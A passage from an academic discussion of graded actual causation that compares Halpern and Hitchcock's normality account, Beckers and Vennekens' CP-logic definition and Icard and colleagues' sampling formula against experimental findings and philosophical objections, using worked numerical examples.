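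Anne's spilled gasoline and Bob's cigarette illustrate the same difference. Suppose the norms assign a probability of 0.05 to Anne's negligence, 0.1 to carelessness like Bob's and 0.01 to malice. Anne's causal strength is then 0.95 whether Bob is careless or malicious, while Bob's is 0.9 if he is careless and 0.99 if he is malicious. Malice therefore makes Bob a stronger cause than Anne, as it does for Halpern and Hitchcock. In their account, however, it also makes Anne's best witness less normal, whereas here her strength stays the same. The graded account is therefore further than theirs from the law, which holds that Bob's malice relieves Anne of responsibility.

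P₂ also does not depend on the circumstances in which the cause acted. Suppose heavy rain has a probability of 0.1, and a dam breaks with probability 0.5 in heavy rain and 0.001 in ordinary weather. It rains heavily and the dam holds. Halpern and Hitchcock can count its holding as a cause of the town's staying dry, because a break would have been just as typical in that rain. In the final definition, P₂ is the overall probability of a break, 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.05, so the dam is a very weak cause. The generator starts every time the power fails, but it gets 0.9 because the power rarely fails. Both protected people when needed, but the definition gives them different strengths because of how often they are active at other times.

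### Norms that change what would have happened

The translation had to avoid strict norms, those with a probability of 0 or 1. The final definition makes no comparison with the actual world, so it allows the law

(Prof : 0.7 {0}) ←

and gives the professor a value of exactly 1.

Strict norms create two problems that Beckers and Vennekens do not discuss. First, all violations count equally, so if the norms against carelessness, negligence and malice are all strict, Anne and Bob have the same causal strength whatever Bob intended. Second, anyone who does exactly what a norm demands is excluded as a cause. If a driver must stop at a red light, and the norm for stopping is 1, then P₂ is 0 and her stopping did not cause the pedestrian to escape injury. For required acts, the final definition gives the same verdict it was designed to avoid in the contest.

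Norms also affect P₁, through any law that is still open. In the story of the poisoned meal, suppose the murderer poisons the dessert with probability 0.5, the backup replaces a failed assassin with probability 0.8, and the assassin acts with probability 0.1. Without norms, P₁ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and P₂ is 0.9, so the assassin's value is 0.09. If we add a strict norm against poisoning to all three laws, the definition treats the other two as certain not to poison anyone, and the assassin's value becomes 1.

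A value of 1 fits the judgment that the assassin killed the victim, but P₁ no longer describes what would have happened without him. The backup would very probably have poisoned the meal, and the norm against doing so does not lower that probability. Halpern and Hitchcock use normality to choose among witnesses and let the equations determine every counterfactual. Beckers and Vennekens say that norms do not influence how a theory behaves, yet in their final definition norms help determine the probability of the effect under an intervention.

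As in the translation, a norm replaces the frequency, so the reliable and the unreliable neighbour remain equally strong causes of the flowers' death.

### What a number cannot leave open

The final definition no longer excludes anything for being normal. In an ordinary room where oxygen is present with probability 0.999, the oxygen is a cause of the fire with strength 0.001. If each of the 99 doctors who were not assigned to Billy had a 0.001 probability of treating him, each doctor's inaction is also a cause, with strength 0.001, of his continued illness. One can read such values as "hardly a cause", but a court that needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

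Because normality can no longer exclude a cause, more depends on the underlying definition of cause. The unneeded antidote gets the value 0 because Beckers and Vennekens' working definition, adapted from Ned Hall's, holds fixed that nobody added poison, so the victim would have survived without the antidote. If the definition let the poison vary, with a probability of 0.1 for each substance, then P₁ would be 0.1 and P₂ would be 0.9, and the antidote would be a cause with strength 0.09. Halpern and Hitchcock designed their exclusion rule to remove such witnesses from the 2005 definition. Beckers and Vennekens' final definition could only give them a low causal strength.

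Using probabilities also removes incomparability, because any two numbers are either ordered or equal. A modeller who sees no basis for ranking lightning against arson must still assign each a probability, and so must rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Rarity and wrongdoing may have no common scale, but once a frequency and a norm each enter a product, the results are on the same scale. The assistant's 0.2 measures how often assistants leave pens, while the professor's 0.99 measures how strongly the department objects to his taking one. Whether the professor is nearly five times as strong a cause depends on the number someone chose for the rule.

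In exchange, the definition handles chance events that depend on other events, such as the later throws, and it drops the sharp cutoff at the actual world. One can also still apply it to different definitions of cause. Beckers and Vennekens say that it handles all of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples as well as their translation did, which is a weaker claim than saying that it agrees with Halpern and Hitchcock. The assassin whose backup would certainly have acted still gets the value 0, because P₁ is 0.

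### What became of the proposal

Beckers and Vennekens still pursued the approach in their 2016 journal article. In his thesis that year, Beckers kept the final definition unchanged but used simple but-for dependence as the working definition in his examples.

In the next chapter of the thesis, Beckers undermines the definition that the 2015 paper had used for that purpose, a version adapted from Hall, by showing that it is sensitive to details irrelevant to the case. When the assassin's backup is ready with probability 0.1, the assassin's causal strength is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the case also includes a driver outside who leaves if the backup is not ready, her being unready would bring about a new event, the driver's departure, so the definition holds her readiness fixed. Without the assassin she would then certainly have poisoned the drink, so P₁ and the causal strength drop to 0 and the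 assassin is no longer a cause, even though the driver did nothing in the actual story.

Beckers describes the first half of the thesis as practical, concerned with quantifying causation and its dependence on context, and the second half as purely theoretical. In the second half he returns to structural equations and looks for principles that any definition of actual causation should satisfy. Beckers and Vennekens (2018) develop that project in *A principled approach to defining actual causation*. They define causation as a compromise between dependence and production, using structural equations with the timing of events added. Production is necessary but not sufficient for causation on this view. Structural equations alone do not represent how normal an event is, so grading the causes that this definition picks out would also require a normality order or a set of probabilities.

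## Causal strength from sampled alternatives, and what experiments show

In the pens experiments, people judged the assistant to be more of a cause when the professor was no longer breaking a rule. Beckers and Vennekens's final definition cannot reproduce this result because, when an outcome needs two causes, it makes the strength of each depend only on how abnormal that cause is. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe 2017) proposes a formula in which the strength also depends on how normal the other cause is. Knobe had run the original pens experiment with Fraser. The formula describes how people judge causes, not what causation is. Its central idea, that people imagine alternatives at random but imagine normal ones more often, had already appeared in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe 2016).

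### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose someone wonders whether C caused E. On this account, she imagines a series of alternative situations. If C is absent from the one she imagines, she checks whether E would have failed to happen, which tests whether C was necessary. If C is present, she checks whether C would have brought about E, which tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C as a cause is the share of her tests that succeed. With enough samples, this share approaches

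κ(C, E) = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S.

P(C = 1) is the probability that an imagined situation contains C, and P(C = 0) is the probability that it does not. N is the probability that E fails when C is removed, and S is the probability that E occurs when C is put in place.

The test for N keeps the other causes at their actual values, while the test for S draws them afresh, so they may be absent. Icard and colleagues take this asymmetry from the philosopher James Woodward. In his view, people count something as less of a cause if it was sufficient only because of accidents of the situation, but not if it was necessary because of them.

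P is meant to measure normality in general, so it is higher for events that are frequent or conform to a rule. Icard and colleagues do not say how frequency and conformity to a rule combine. As evidence that both affect what people imagine, they cite studies in which people who had to supply an alternative to a story tended to mention common or morally better possibilities. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people really draw samples. The formula could be kept without that assumption if P simply stood for how normal an event is.

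Icard and colleagues work out the formula only for two independent causes of a single outcome. In more complicated cases, N depends on which variables one holds fixed, and they leave that choice open. Condition AC2 of the Halpern–Pearl definition restricts that choice, so the formula needs a definition of this kind and does not replace one.

### A rare cause and a common one

Let C have normality 0.1 and A have normality 0.9, and suppose that both occurred. If E needs both, then removing C while A stays in place always prevents E, so N is 1. Putting C in place brings about E only if A is also present, so S is P(A). The formula becomes

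κ(C, E) = 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)).

Out of 100 imagined situations, 90 lack the rare cause, C, and all of them pass the test for necessity. The other 10 contain C, and 9 of these also contain the common cause, A. C therefore passes 99 tests and has strength 0.99. The 10 situations that lack A also pass, but only 9 of the 90 that contain A also contain C, so A passes 19 tests and has strength 0.19.

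If either cause is enough on its own, removing C while A stays in place changes nothing, so N is 0. Putting C in place always produces E, so S is 1. The strength of C is then P(C), which is 0.1 for the rare cause and 0.9 for the common one, so the order is reversed.

Halpern and Hitchcock's account cannot reverse the order when either cause is enough on its own, because both causes then have the same witness, the world with neither cause and no effect. If both causes are atypical, this witness is more normal than the actual world, so both count as causes and tie. If one is typical, as here, the witness is more typical than the actual world on one variable and less typical on the other. The two worlds are then incomparable by default, and neither event counts as a cause. A modeller could instead rank worlds by their total probability. The witness and the actual world both have probability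 0.09, so both events would count as causes and tie again.

Beckers and Vennekens's final definition also ties A and C. It leaves A to chance when testing C, because without A, C alone would still have produced E and nothing new would have happened. If an intervention removes C, E fails with probability 0.1. Multiplying this by 0.9, the probability that C is absent, gives 0.09. The two factors swap when testing A, so the product is the same.

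| | Both needed: rare cause | Both needed: common cause | Either enough: rare cause | Either enough: common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock | a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Final CP-logic definition | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sampling formula | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When both causes are needed, all three accounts favour the rare one. They disagree when either cause is enough, and the disagreement is larger if both causes are rare, as with lightning and arson in the dry forest. If each has normality 0.1, Halpern and Hitchcock count both as causes and the CP-logic definition gives each a strength of 0.81, but the sampling formula gives each only 0.1.

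The sampling formula handles the unneeded antidote better. The assassin's restraint and the bodyguard's antidote were each enough for the victim to survive. Because restraint is normal and adding an antidote is not, the same numbers give the restraint strength 0.9 and the antidote 0.1. This fits the natural judgement that the victim survived because the assassin changed his mind. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the restraint can count as a cause only if the antidote does too.

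It also does better with the pens. Suppose the assistant takes a pen with probability 0.8, and the rule against the professor's taking one gives his action a normality of 0.01. The professor's strength is 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998, and the assistant's is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.208. If we remove the rule and let the professor take pens with probability 0.7, his strength falls to 0.86 and the assistant's rises to 0.76. Ratings in the repeated experiment moved in the same directions, but each by about a point, whereas the formula raises the assistant's strength four times as much as it lowers the professor's.

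### When one cause overshadows another

The assistant's rise is an example of what Icard and colleagues call supersession, in which an abnormal event makes another cause of the same outcome seem weaker. Kominsky and colleagues had tested for this effect in *Causal superseding* (2015), and Icard and colleagues built their formula to fit the results.

In one story from those experiments, Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin. He wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2, which the dice are very likely to do. In a second version, the dice must total more than 11. In both versions, the coin lands heads and he rolls 12, so he wins. Participants were significantly less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when the dice had to total more than 11, although nothing about the coin had changed. When either the coin or the dice was enough to win, the difficulty of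 the roll did not affect the coin's rating.

The dice beat 2 with probability 35/36 and beat 11 with probability 1/36, so we can calculate what each account implies for the coin.

| | Both needed, easy roll | Both needed, hard roll | Either enough, easy roll | Either enough, hard roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock | the only cause | a worse cause than the dice | not a cause | a cause, tied with the dice |
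| Final CP-logic definition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Sampling formula | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sampling formula fits both findings. Halpern and Hitchcock's account correctly predicts that the coin seems a weaker cause when both successes are needed, because the hard roll then has a more normal witness than the coin flip. But it also predicts that the hard roll makes the coin seem a stronger cause when either success is enough, and the experiment found no such effect. The CP-logic definition gets both cases wrong.

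Kominsky and colleagues found the same pattern when someone broke a rule. In their story, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy enter at the same time. People rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. If one person was enough to set the detector off, Billy's disobedience had no effect on Suzy's rating.

### The rule-breaker who counts for less

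Those results are weak evidence for the formula because it was built to fit them. But it also made a new prediction about Billy himself. When either person alone can set off the detector, his causal strength equals the normality of his action, so breaking a rule should make him less of a cause.

Icard and colleagues ran two experiments to check. For each, they recruited 480 American workers online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded those who misunderstood the story, leaving 426 in the first and 370 in the second. Each participant read one of four stories, in one of four versions, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a particular event caused the outcome. In the first experiment, Billy either obeyed or broke a rule while Suzy always behaved properly. The second varied probability instead. In one of its stories, a professor applies to two university committees for new computers,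 and the budget committee approves applications either almost always or almost never.

| The candidate cause | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| is improbable | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| is probable | 4.58 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, participants judged abnormal events more causal than normal ones when both causes were needed, and less causal when either was enough. All four differences are statistically significant, and the drop in the right-hand column did not vary significantly between stories. The CP-logic definition predicts a rise there instead. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, Billy is not a cause in either version of the right-hand column, because Suzy's behaviour is always normal, so a world without it is not an admissible witness.

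The formula predicts the directions of the effects better than their sizes. If an event's normality falls by some amount, the formula lowers its causal strength by the same amount when either cause is enough. When both causes are needed, it raises the event's strength by that amount multiplied by 1 − P(A), where P(A) is the normality of the other cause. The drops should therefore be bigger than the rises whenever P(A) is above zero. In the experiments, the rises were bigger. Breaking a rule raised the rating by 2.24 points when both causes were needed and lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. For improbable events, the rise was 1.00 and the drop 0.78. This comparison assumes that a point on the rating scale means the same in both kinds of story, which may not be true. Even so, some factor outside the formula seems to add to the rises, especially when someone breaks a rule.

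### A hundred pairs of probabilities

These experiments compared events that were very likely with events that were very unlikely. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities in small steps. In their story, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking. In the first experiment, he wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right, and he draws both. Participants saw a picture of the boxes' contents. The proportions of green and of blue each ranged from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 100 combinations. The 999 participants each judged up to five combinations, rating from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. In the second experiment, with 1,013 participants, either ball was enough to win.

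To compare these ratings with Halpern and Hitchcock's account, Morris and colleagues assumed that drawing a green ball is typical if its probability is above 0.5. Under the account, when both balls are needed, green should then stop being a cause once its probability exceeds 0.5. The translation of the account into CP-logic has the same jump. The ratings instead declined gradually as green became more common, and fell sharply only when every ball in the left box was green. People also rated green higher when blue was more common, and this effect was a little stronger than the effect of green's own probability. The final CP-logic definition misses it, because it gives green a strength of 1 − P(green) whatever the probability of blue.

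Morris and colleagues then correlated each account's predictions with the average ratings across the 100 combinations. The sampling formula reached a correlation of 0.73, significantly better than their version of Halpern and Hitchcock's account. An older measure, which defines causal strength as how much learning that the cause occurred raises the probability of the effect, P(E | C) − P(E), did equally well.

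When either ball was enough, the sampling formula had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings and was clearly the best of the accounts tested. People rated green as more causal when it was more common, as the formula implies. The older measure gives (1 − P(green)) × (1 − P(blue)) here, which falls as green becomes more common. The final CP-logic definition gives the same value, so the experiment also counts against that definition, although Morris and colleagues did not test it by name.

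However, one result favours the product. People rated green slightly lower when blue was more common, whereas the sampling formula makes green's strength independent of how common blue is. Kominsky and colleagues had found no such effect. Morris and colleagues advise caution, because most of the effect came from cases in which blue was certain, and it was tiny when those cases were excluded.

Every account also had trouble with cases where a ball was certain to be drawn. When both balls were needed and green was certain, green's average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.27, although the trend at lower probabilities pointed to between 0.41 and 0.44. When blue was certain, green's probability made no difference to its rating until green was certain too. Morris and colleagues say that no account captured these patterns, but the sampling formula captures part of the second, because it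 gives green a strength of exactly 1 whenever blue is certain. The formula fails when green is certain. It then makes green's strength equal to the probability of blue, so blue's probability should affect green's rating more than it does when green is less likely, yet it had no detectable effect between 0.1 and 0.9.

Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. When both balls were needed, about 70 per cent of the average ratings lay between 4 and 6, but only 20 per cent of the individual ratings did. Some of the smooth gradation may therefore come from averaging over people who mostly agreed with the causal claim and people who mostly disagreed with it. That would fit the sampling account, since somebody who imagines only one alternative gets a yes or no, and the formula then gives the proportion of people who get a yes. But it would also fit an account on which causation is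 all or nothing and people differ over where to draw the line.

### Correlation instead of necessity

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, keep the idea that people sample alternatives but change both how they sample and what they do with the samples. They argue that people imagine situations that are likely and also close to what actually happened. For each variable that no other variable in the model influences, a person copies the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a value according to its ordinary probability. If an event that happened had probability p, it therefore appears in a sample with probability

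q = s + (1 − s) × p.

They take this rule from earlier work by Lucas and Charles Kemp on how people answer "what if" questions. The person then judges C by how strongly C and E are correlated across the samples, at least in simple cases where nothing influences both. For two independent causes that are both needed, the correlation works out as

√( q(A) × (1 − q(C)) / (1 − q(C) × q(A)) ).

If either cause is enough, we replace each q with 1 − q. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. With that value, the rare and common causes from the earlier example have strengths of 0.95 and 0.28 when both are needed, and 0.14 and 0.49 when either is enough. The sampling formula ranks the causes in the same order, so experiments with two causes can hardly separate the accounts. One difference is that when either cause is enough, the correlation also falls as the other cause becomes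 more common, which is the small effect that Morris and colleagues found. But when blue is certain in that game, Joe always wins, so the outcome doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. People still gave green an average rating of 0.64.

To distinguish between the accounts, Quillien and Lucas used games with three or four urns. In the simplest game, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two urns 1 ball in 10 is coloured, and in the other two 9 in 10 are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win and the sampling formula reduces to P(C) × S. If S is the chance of winning when that draw succeeds and the others are left to chance, a rare draw has strength 0.1 × 0.828, or about 0.08, and a common one 0.9 × 0.172, or about 0.15. The formula therefore predicts that the common draws will seem more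 causal, but the 37 participants in this study judged the rare draws more causal, as the correlation account predicts.

Their later games had more participants. One uses three urns, in which 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the balls are coloured, and a player needs two coloured balls to win. In another, the player needs an orange ball from an urn where 95 per cent are orange, and at least one purple ball from two urns where 90 per cent and 5 per cent are purple. Quillien and Lucas did not test Halpern and Hitchcock's account, but we can work out its verdicts from the default guideline if we treat coloured and uncoloured draws from a 50 per cent urn as equally typical.

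| What the player drew | Average ratings, 1 to 9 | Halpern and Hitchcock's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| four coloured balls where three win | 10% urns 6.45, 90% urns 5.35 | only the draws from the 10% urns are causes |
| three coloured balls where two win | 5% urn 5.52, 50% urn 6.52, 95% urn 5.12 | 5% and 50% urns tie, 95% urn is not a cause |
| the same game, but black from the 95% urn | 5% urn 7.65, 50% urn 6.36 | both are causes, 5% urn is better |
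| orange and two purple | orange 7.44, 90% purple 6.17, 5% purple 4.11 | nothing is a cause |
| the same game, but black from the 90% purple urn | 5% purple 7.57, orange 6.95 | only the 5% purple draw is a cause |

In the second row, people favoured the 50 per cent urn, which shows that they do not simply prefer rare causes or common ones. They favoured it because the 5 per cent urn usually yields a black ball and the 95 per cent urn a coloured one, so the result of the game usually depends on the 50 per cent urn. The sampling formula wrongly favours the 95 per cent urn here. The third row differs only in the outcome of one draw, yet people favoured the 5 per cent urn over the 50 per cent one. The comparison between the fourth and fifth rows is similar, and in each pair the change in people's judgements supports the idea that they stay close to the actual situation when they imagine alternatives.

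Halpern and Hitchcock's account does surprisingly well in the first three rows for one that uses no numbers. Its only clear error there is to tie the 5 and 50 per cent urns. It fails badly in the fourth row. Every witness lacks the orange ball or the ball from the 90 per cent purple urn, both of which are typical. The best witness for each draw also lacks the rare purple ball, so it is incomparable in normality with the actual world. The account therefore implies that nothing caused the win, though people readily attributed it to the orange ball. Comparing worlds by total probability would make all three draws causes, but would rank both purple draws above the orange one.

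The evidence does not clearly favour the correlation account either. In the games of the second and third rows, its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.99, against 0.67 for the sampling formula, but these figures come from only five averages. In the orange and purple games the sampling formula did better, at 0.98 against 0.80. When individual ratings were used, the two fit almost equally well. Quillien and Lucas's experiments varied only probabilities, so they do not show whether a rule changes what people sample in the way that a probability does.

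### Pairs of causes and uncertain outcomes

*Plural Causes* (2026) extends the comparison to causes with more than one part. It describes an experiment in which participants rated single draws from urns and pairs of draws. The probability of a draw affected both kinds of rating. If people rated a pair by combining the ratings of its members, the pair from the low and intermediate urns should have scored the same as the pair from the intermediate and high urns. The scores differed significantly, and both the sampling formula and the correlation account fit the difference if one treats the pair as a single cause.

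Halpern and Hitchcock's account would need a larger change to cover such judgments. Its minimality condition, AC3, prevents a pair from being a cause if either member alone is one. The exclusion rule can make a pair a cause by disqualifying its members, as with the two officers who always turn their keys together, but the account assigns no grade to a pair whose members are individually causes.

In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado compared the sampling formula with a competing hypothesis while controlling for what the people in the story knew. Their first experiment favoured the formula. In the second, the causes made the outcome likely but not certain, and how usual an action was no longer affected its causal rating.

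That is hard to square with the formula when both causes are needed. Suppose that the two together bring about E with probability r. Without C there is still no E, so N remains 1, while S falls to r × P(A). The strength of C becomes

1 − P(C) × (1 − r × P(A)),

and the smaller r is, the more the normality of C should matter. When either cause is enough, a less reliable outcome can weaken the effect of normality, because removing C may now prevent E, and so N is no longer 0. The formula can therefore accommodate the finding for one causal structure but not for both.

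### Cause or responsibility

Several psychologists and philosophers think that experiments about rule-breaking measure something other than causal judgment. According to Mark Alicke and colleagues, people who disapprove of someone exaggerate that person's causal role. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose hold that calling an agent the cause of a bad outcome mostly means holding the agent responsible for it. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann attribute the effect to how participants understand the question, and argue that rules and frequencies need separate explanations. If any of these views is right, the pen experiment may show little about how people work out causes, and a formula for causal strength should not have to reproduce its results.

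Icard and colleagues reply with the case in which one person is enough to set off the detector. Billy is no less to blame in this case for entering a room he was told to avoid, yet in such stories his disobedience lowered his causal rating from 4.18 to 3.25. An account based on blame predicts a rise or no change. This is the strongest evidence against explaining everything by blame. It is a bigger problem for Alicke than for Sytsma and colleagues, because responsibility can also mean having a job to do, and someone who enters as instructed may seem responsible for the alarm in a way that an intruder does not.

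Causal judgments about games with balls and dice are harder for a theory of responsibility to explain, because nobody is to blame for a lucky draw. If only norms determined the order of worlds, as Livengood and colleagues propose, the effects of probability in these games would go unexplained, so the proposal could at most cover judgments about agents. Even for agents, the evidence is mixed. Participants judged a committee that rarely approved applications to be more of a cause than one that usually did, but in the experiment by Sytsma and colleagues they judged a person who rarely took pens to be less of a cause than one who usually did.

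Rules do seem to have their own effect. Icard and colleagues cite an experiment by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby, who changed the pens story so that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. If rules and frequencies are combined into a single measure of normality, the rule must weigh much more than the frequency in this case, and the formula does not explain why.

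Blame may also account for part of the mismatch in effect sizes. If disapproval raises a rule-breaker's rating in every kind of story, it would enlarge the rise when both causes are needed and shrink the drop when either is enough, which matches the direction of the mismatch. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the rating less than in the others, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good. They accept that blame and sampling may both affect the ratings. But a smaller mismatch remained when the cause was improbable but broke no rule, so blame cannot explain all of it.

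In *What Explains Causal Selection*, Woodward (2026) questions the assumption, common to many of these disputes, that there is one causal concept for the experiments to reveal. He argues that singling out one cause among several is only one kind of causal judgment, and that no single concept underlies them all. On this view, people who call the professor the cause may be using the word correctly, even if they would also agree that the shortage depended just as much on the assistant.

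## Whether normality belongs in a definition of cause

Experiments can show that people's causal judgments depend on what they find normal, but they can't show that a definition of causation should too. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) point out in *Cause without Default* that people also misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, and nobody proposes to change the probability calculus to match. They argue that normality affects causal judgments through general biases in how people think, and that building it into the definition mistakes a bias for part of the concept of causation.

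The bias in people's causal judgments can't be a simple preference for abnormal events, since Icard and colleagues found that people rated the abnormal event as less of a cause when either of two causes was enough to produce the outcome. This finding doesn't rule out a more complicated bias, so the dispute depends on what a definition of actual causation is for.

### Where objectivity stops

Halpern and Hitchcock expect many readers to dislike the consequences of their account. People disagree about what is normal, so causation would become subjective. Some norms, such as laws and office policies, are human inventions, so it would also be socially constructed. Moral norms would make it value-laden, conflicts between norms would make it depend on the conversation, and degrees of normality would make it vague. They accept all of this for actual causation but hold that the causal structure is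 objective, since once somebody has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about which equations are correct.

They think the distinction is hard to see in ordinary language, because we use the same verb for lightning causing a fire, an assassin causing a death and one neuron causing another to fire. Nothing in the verb shows that we are applying a specialised notion that assigns responsibility after the fact.

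Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different views on the morality of abortion also differed on how abnormal it is to take insufficient care of a fetus, which could lead them to different judgments about what caused a miscarriage. Two such people might agree on every equation, including that better care would have saved the pregnancy, yet disagree about whether the lack of care caused the miscarriage. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, neither need be wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to blame the woman *because* she caused the miscarriage, since disapproval of her conduct has already helped to make her a cause.

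Halpern and Hitchcock defend including norms in their definition on the grounds that it is useful. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we single out causes to find something to correct, and a breach of a norm is often the right thing to correct. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that we look for dependence that carries over to other situations, which favours factors that make a difference in normal circumstances. Both ideas explain why someone investigating a house fire would ignore the oxygen, but neither shows that the oxygen was not a cause.

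John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produce it, and that philosophy gives us no right to call only one of them the cause. Lewis said he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination" among causes. Hall holds that a complete list of a forest fire's causes, in the "egalitarian" sense of "cause", must include the oxygen and the dry wood.

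Lewis and Halpern and Hitchcock agree about more than this suggests:

| | Lewis | Halpern and Hitchcock |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened if things had been different | objective | objective |
| Which events are actual causes | objective, and defined from the row above | depends partly on normality |
| Which cause people pick out as "the" cause | pragmatic | depends on normality |

Lewis disagrees with Halpern and Hitchcock only about the middle row. He counts actual causation among the objective facts and leaves the rest to pragmatics. They think the considerations that lead us to pick out one cause also help determine what the causes are.

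Lewis could almost accept one version of the Halpern–Hitchcock account. Halpern (2014) mentions in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that one can grade causes by their best witnesses without first excluding any. Everything that is a cause on the 2005 definition then remains one, and the normality order only ranks these causes. The oxygen in an ordinary room becomes a poor cause of the fire, which is close to saying that it is a cause not worth mentioning.

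But the unneeded antidote would also become a poor cause of the victim's survival, which is much less plausible. People who deny that the antidote saved him don't mean that its role was too obvious to mention. Halpern and Hitchcock's reason for including normality in the definition therefore rests on cases like the antidote, where the plain definition seems to give a false verdict, rather than cases like the oxygen, where the verdict may only be unhelpful.

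### A train sent at random

Someone might accept that norms belong in the definition and still object that nothing fixes the normality order. Blanchard and Schaffer, quoted in Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016), say that normality comes close to being "a free parameter in an otherwise so precise and objectively constrained formalism". The modeller could choose the verdict first and then find an order that produces it.

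In Nappo's example, an automatic switch sends a train at random, with equal chances, onto a line through the mountains or a line by the sea. Today the sea line is blocked, but the switch sends the train through the mountains, and it arrives. It seems clear that the switch's setting was a cause of the arrival. Yet neither setting is the default or more frequent, no rule favours one, and the switch isn't supposed to point one way rather than the other. Nappo concludes that a modeller can only get the right normality order by working backwards from the verdict.

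Let S be 1 if the switch chooses the mountains, K be 1 if the sea line is blocked and T be 1 if the train arrives:

T = max(S, 1 − K).

S, K and T are all actually 1, and the witness for the switch is S = 0, K = 1, T = 0. The equation is the same as for the dam that held in heavy rain, with the blocked line in place of the rain and the switch in place of the dam. Halpern and Hitchcock could count the dam as a cause only if it was at least as likely to break as to hold. The switch is equally likely to be in either setting, so the two settings are equally typical, the witness is as normal as the actual world, and the switch's setting is a cause.

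Nappo considers another order. Because trains usually arrive, a world where this one arrives may be more normal than one where it doesn't, and the witness would then fail. Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline rules out this order unless the modeller has a special reason for it. Under the guideline, an outcome that follows from its equation counts as typical, and a train sent down a blocked line is expected not to arrive. The guideline and the even chances are therefore enough to settle the case without relying on the verdict.

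The objection is stronger in a variant of the train example. The train travels at 250 km/h, meets a red light and has to stop. At 225 km/h it would have avoided the red light. Most people would say that the speed caused the stop, but the story gives no reason to treat either speed as the normal one. The speed is a cause if the modeller ranks the two speeds as equally typical, but not if she leaves them unranked, and the lack of a reason to prefer either speed supports both choices equally well.

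A real railway would have a timetable. If the scheduled speed is 225 km/h, the account counts the speed as a cause of the stop. If it is 250 km/h, the speed doesn't count as a cause, just as leaving work at the usual 5:30 didn't count as a cause of the commuter's late arrival. So the account makes a prediction here only once we add the scheduled speed, which people who hear the story don't seem to need to reach a judgment.

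In another of Nappo's cases, the switch sends the train onto a blocked mountain line, and engineers clear the block just in time by activating a security system. Activating it may be rare, but it is also their job, so it is abnormal by frequency but normal by function. Nappo then supposes that the engineers distrust their daily reports about the line and activate the system every day as a precaution. Activation is now typical, so a world without it is less normal than the actual one, and the account implies that the engineers did not cause the train's arrival. Nappo still judges that they did, which seems right.

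This is the problem of the working brakes again, and it counts against the exclusion rule. But it doesn't support Nappo's further conclusion that such judgments have nothing to do with normality. Nappo relies on intuitions about a few stories, whereas people's ratings changed when experimenters varied an event's probability. The ratings mostly changed by degrees, which is a reason to prefer grading to exclusion.

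Halpern and Hitchcock reply to the general objection by arguing that people can defend and criticise a normality order on rational grounds, as lawyers do in court. In tort law, for example, a pedestrian who is crossing legally may jump out of the way of a car and injure a bystander. The pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. The reasonable-person standard existed before the accident, so nobody can accuse the court of inventing it to reach the verdict.

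Halpern and Hitchcock also point out that the choice of variables is partly subjective, so the modeller has to justify more than the normality order. But they show in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that a bad choice of variables leads to wrong or meaningless claims about interventions, and a bad order produces no such error. For example, if one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, the model allows an impossible intervention that sets the first to "no" and the second to "yes". Their reply is good when a court, a policy or a frequency supplies a standard for the order, but when nothing does, as with the speed of the train, the order remains a free parameter.

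### Was any poison neutralised?

Blanchard and Schaffer think the normality order is unnecessary because the problem cases come from poor models. They say the model of the unneeded antidote omits the most important fact, that the antidote never neutralised anything. Halpern and Hitchcock describe adding this fact to the model in a footnote and call that repair "arguably preferable" to their own.

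As before, A is 1 if the assassin holds back, B is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and VS is 1 if the victim survives. Let PN be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. The equations are

PN = min(1 − A, B)
VS = max(A, PN).

In the actual world A, B and VS are 1 and PN is 0. To make survival depend on the antidote, we have to set A to 0, so that there is poison in the coffee. The victim then dies without the antidote and lives with it, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) requires that he still live when we return any variable on the route from antidote to survival to its actual value. With A at 0 and PN back at 0, he dies. Moving PN into W doesn't help, because the antidote affects survival only through PN. So the antidote is not a cause, even without a normality order.

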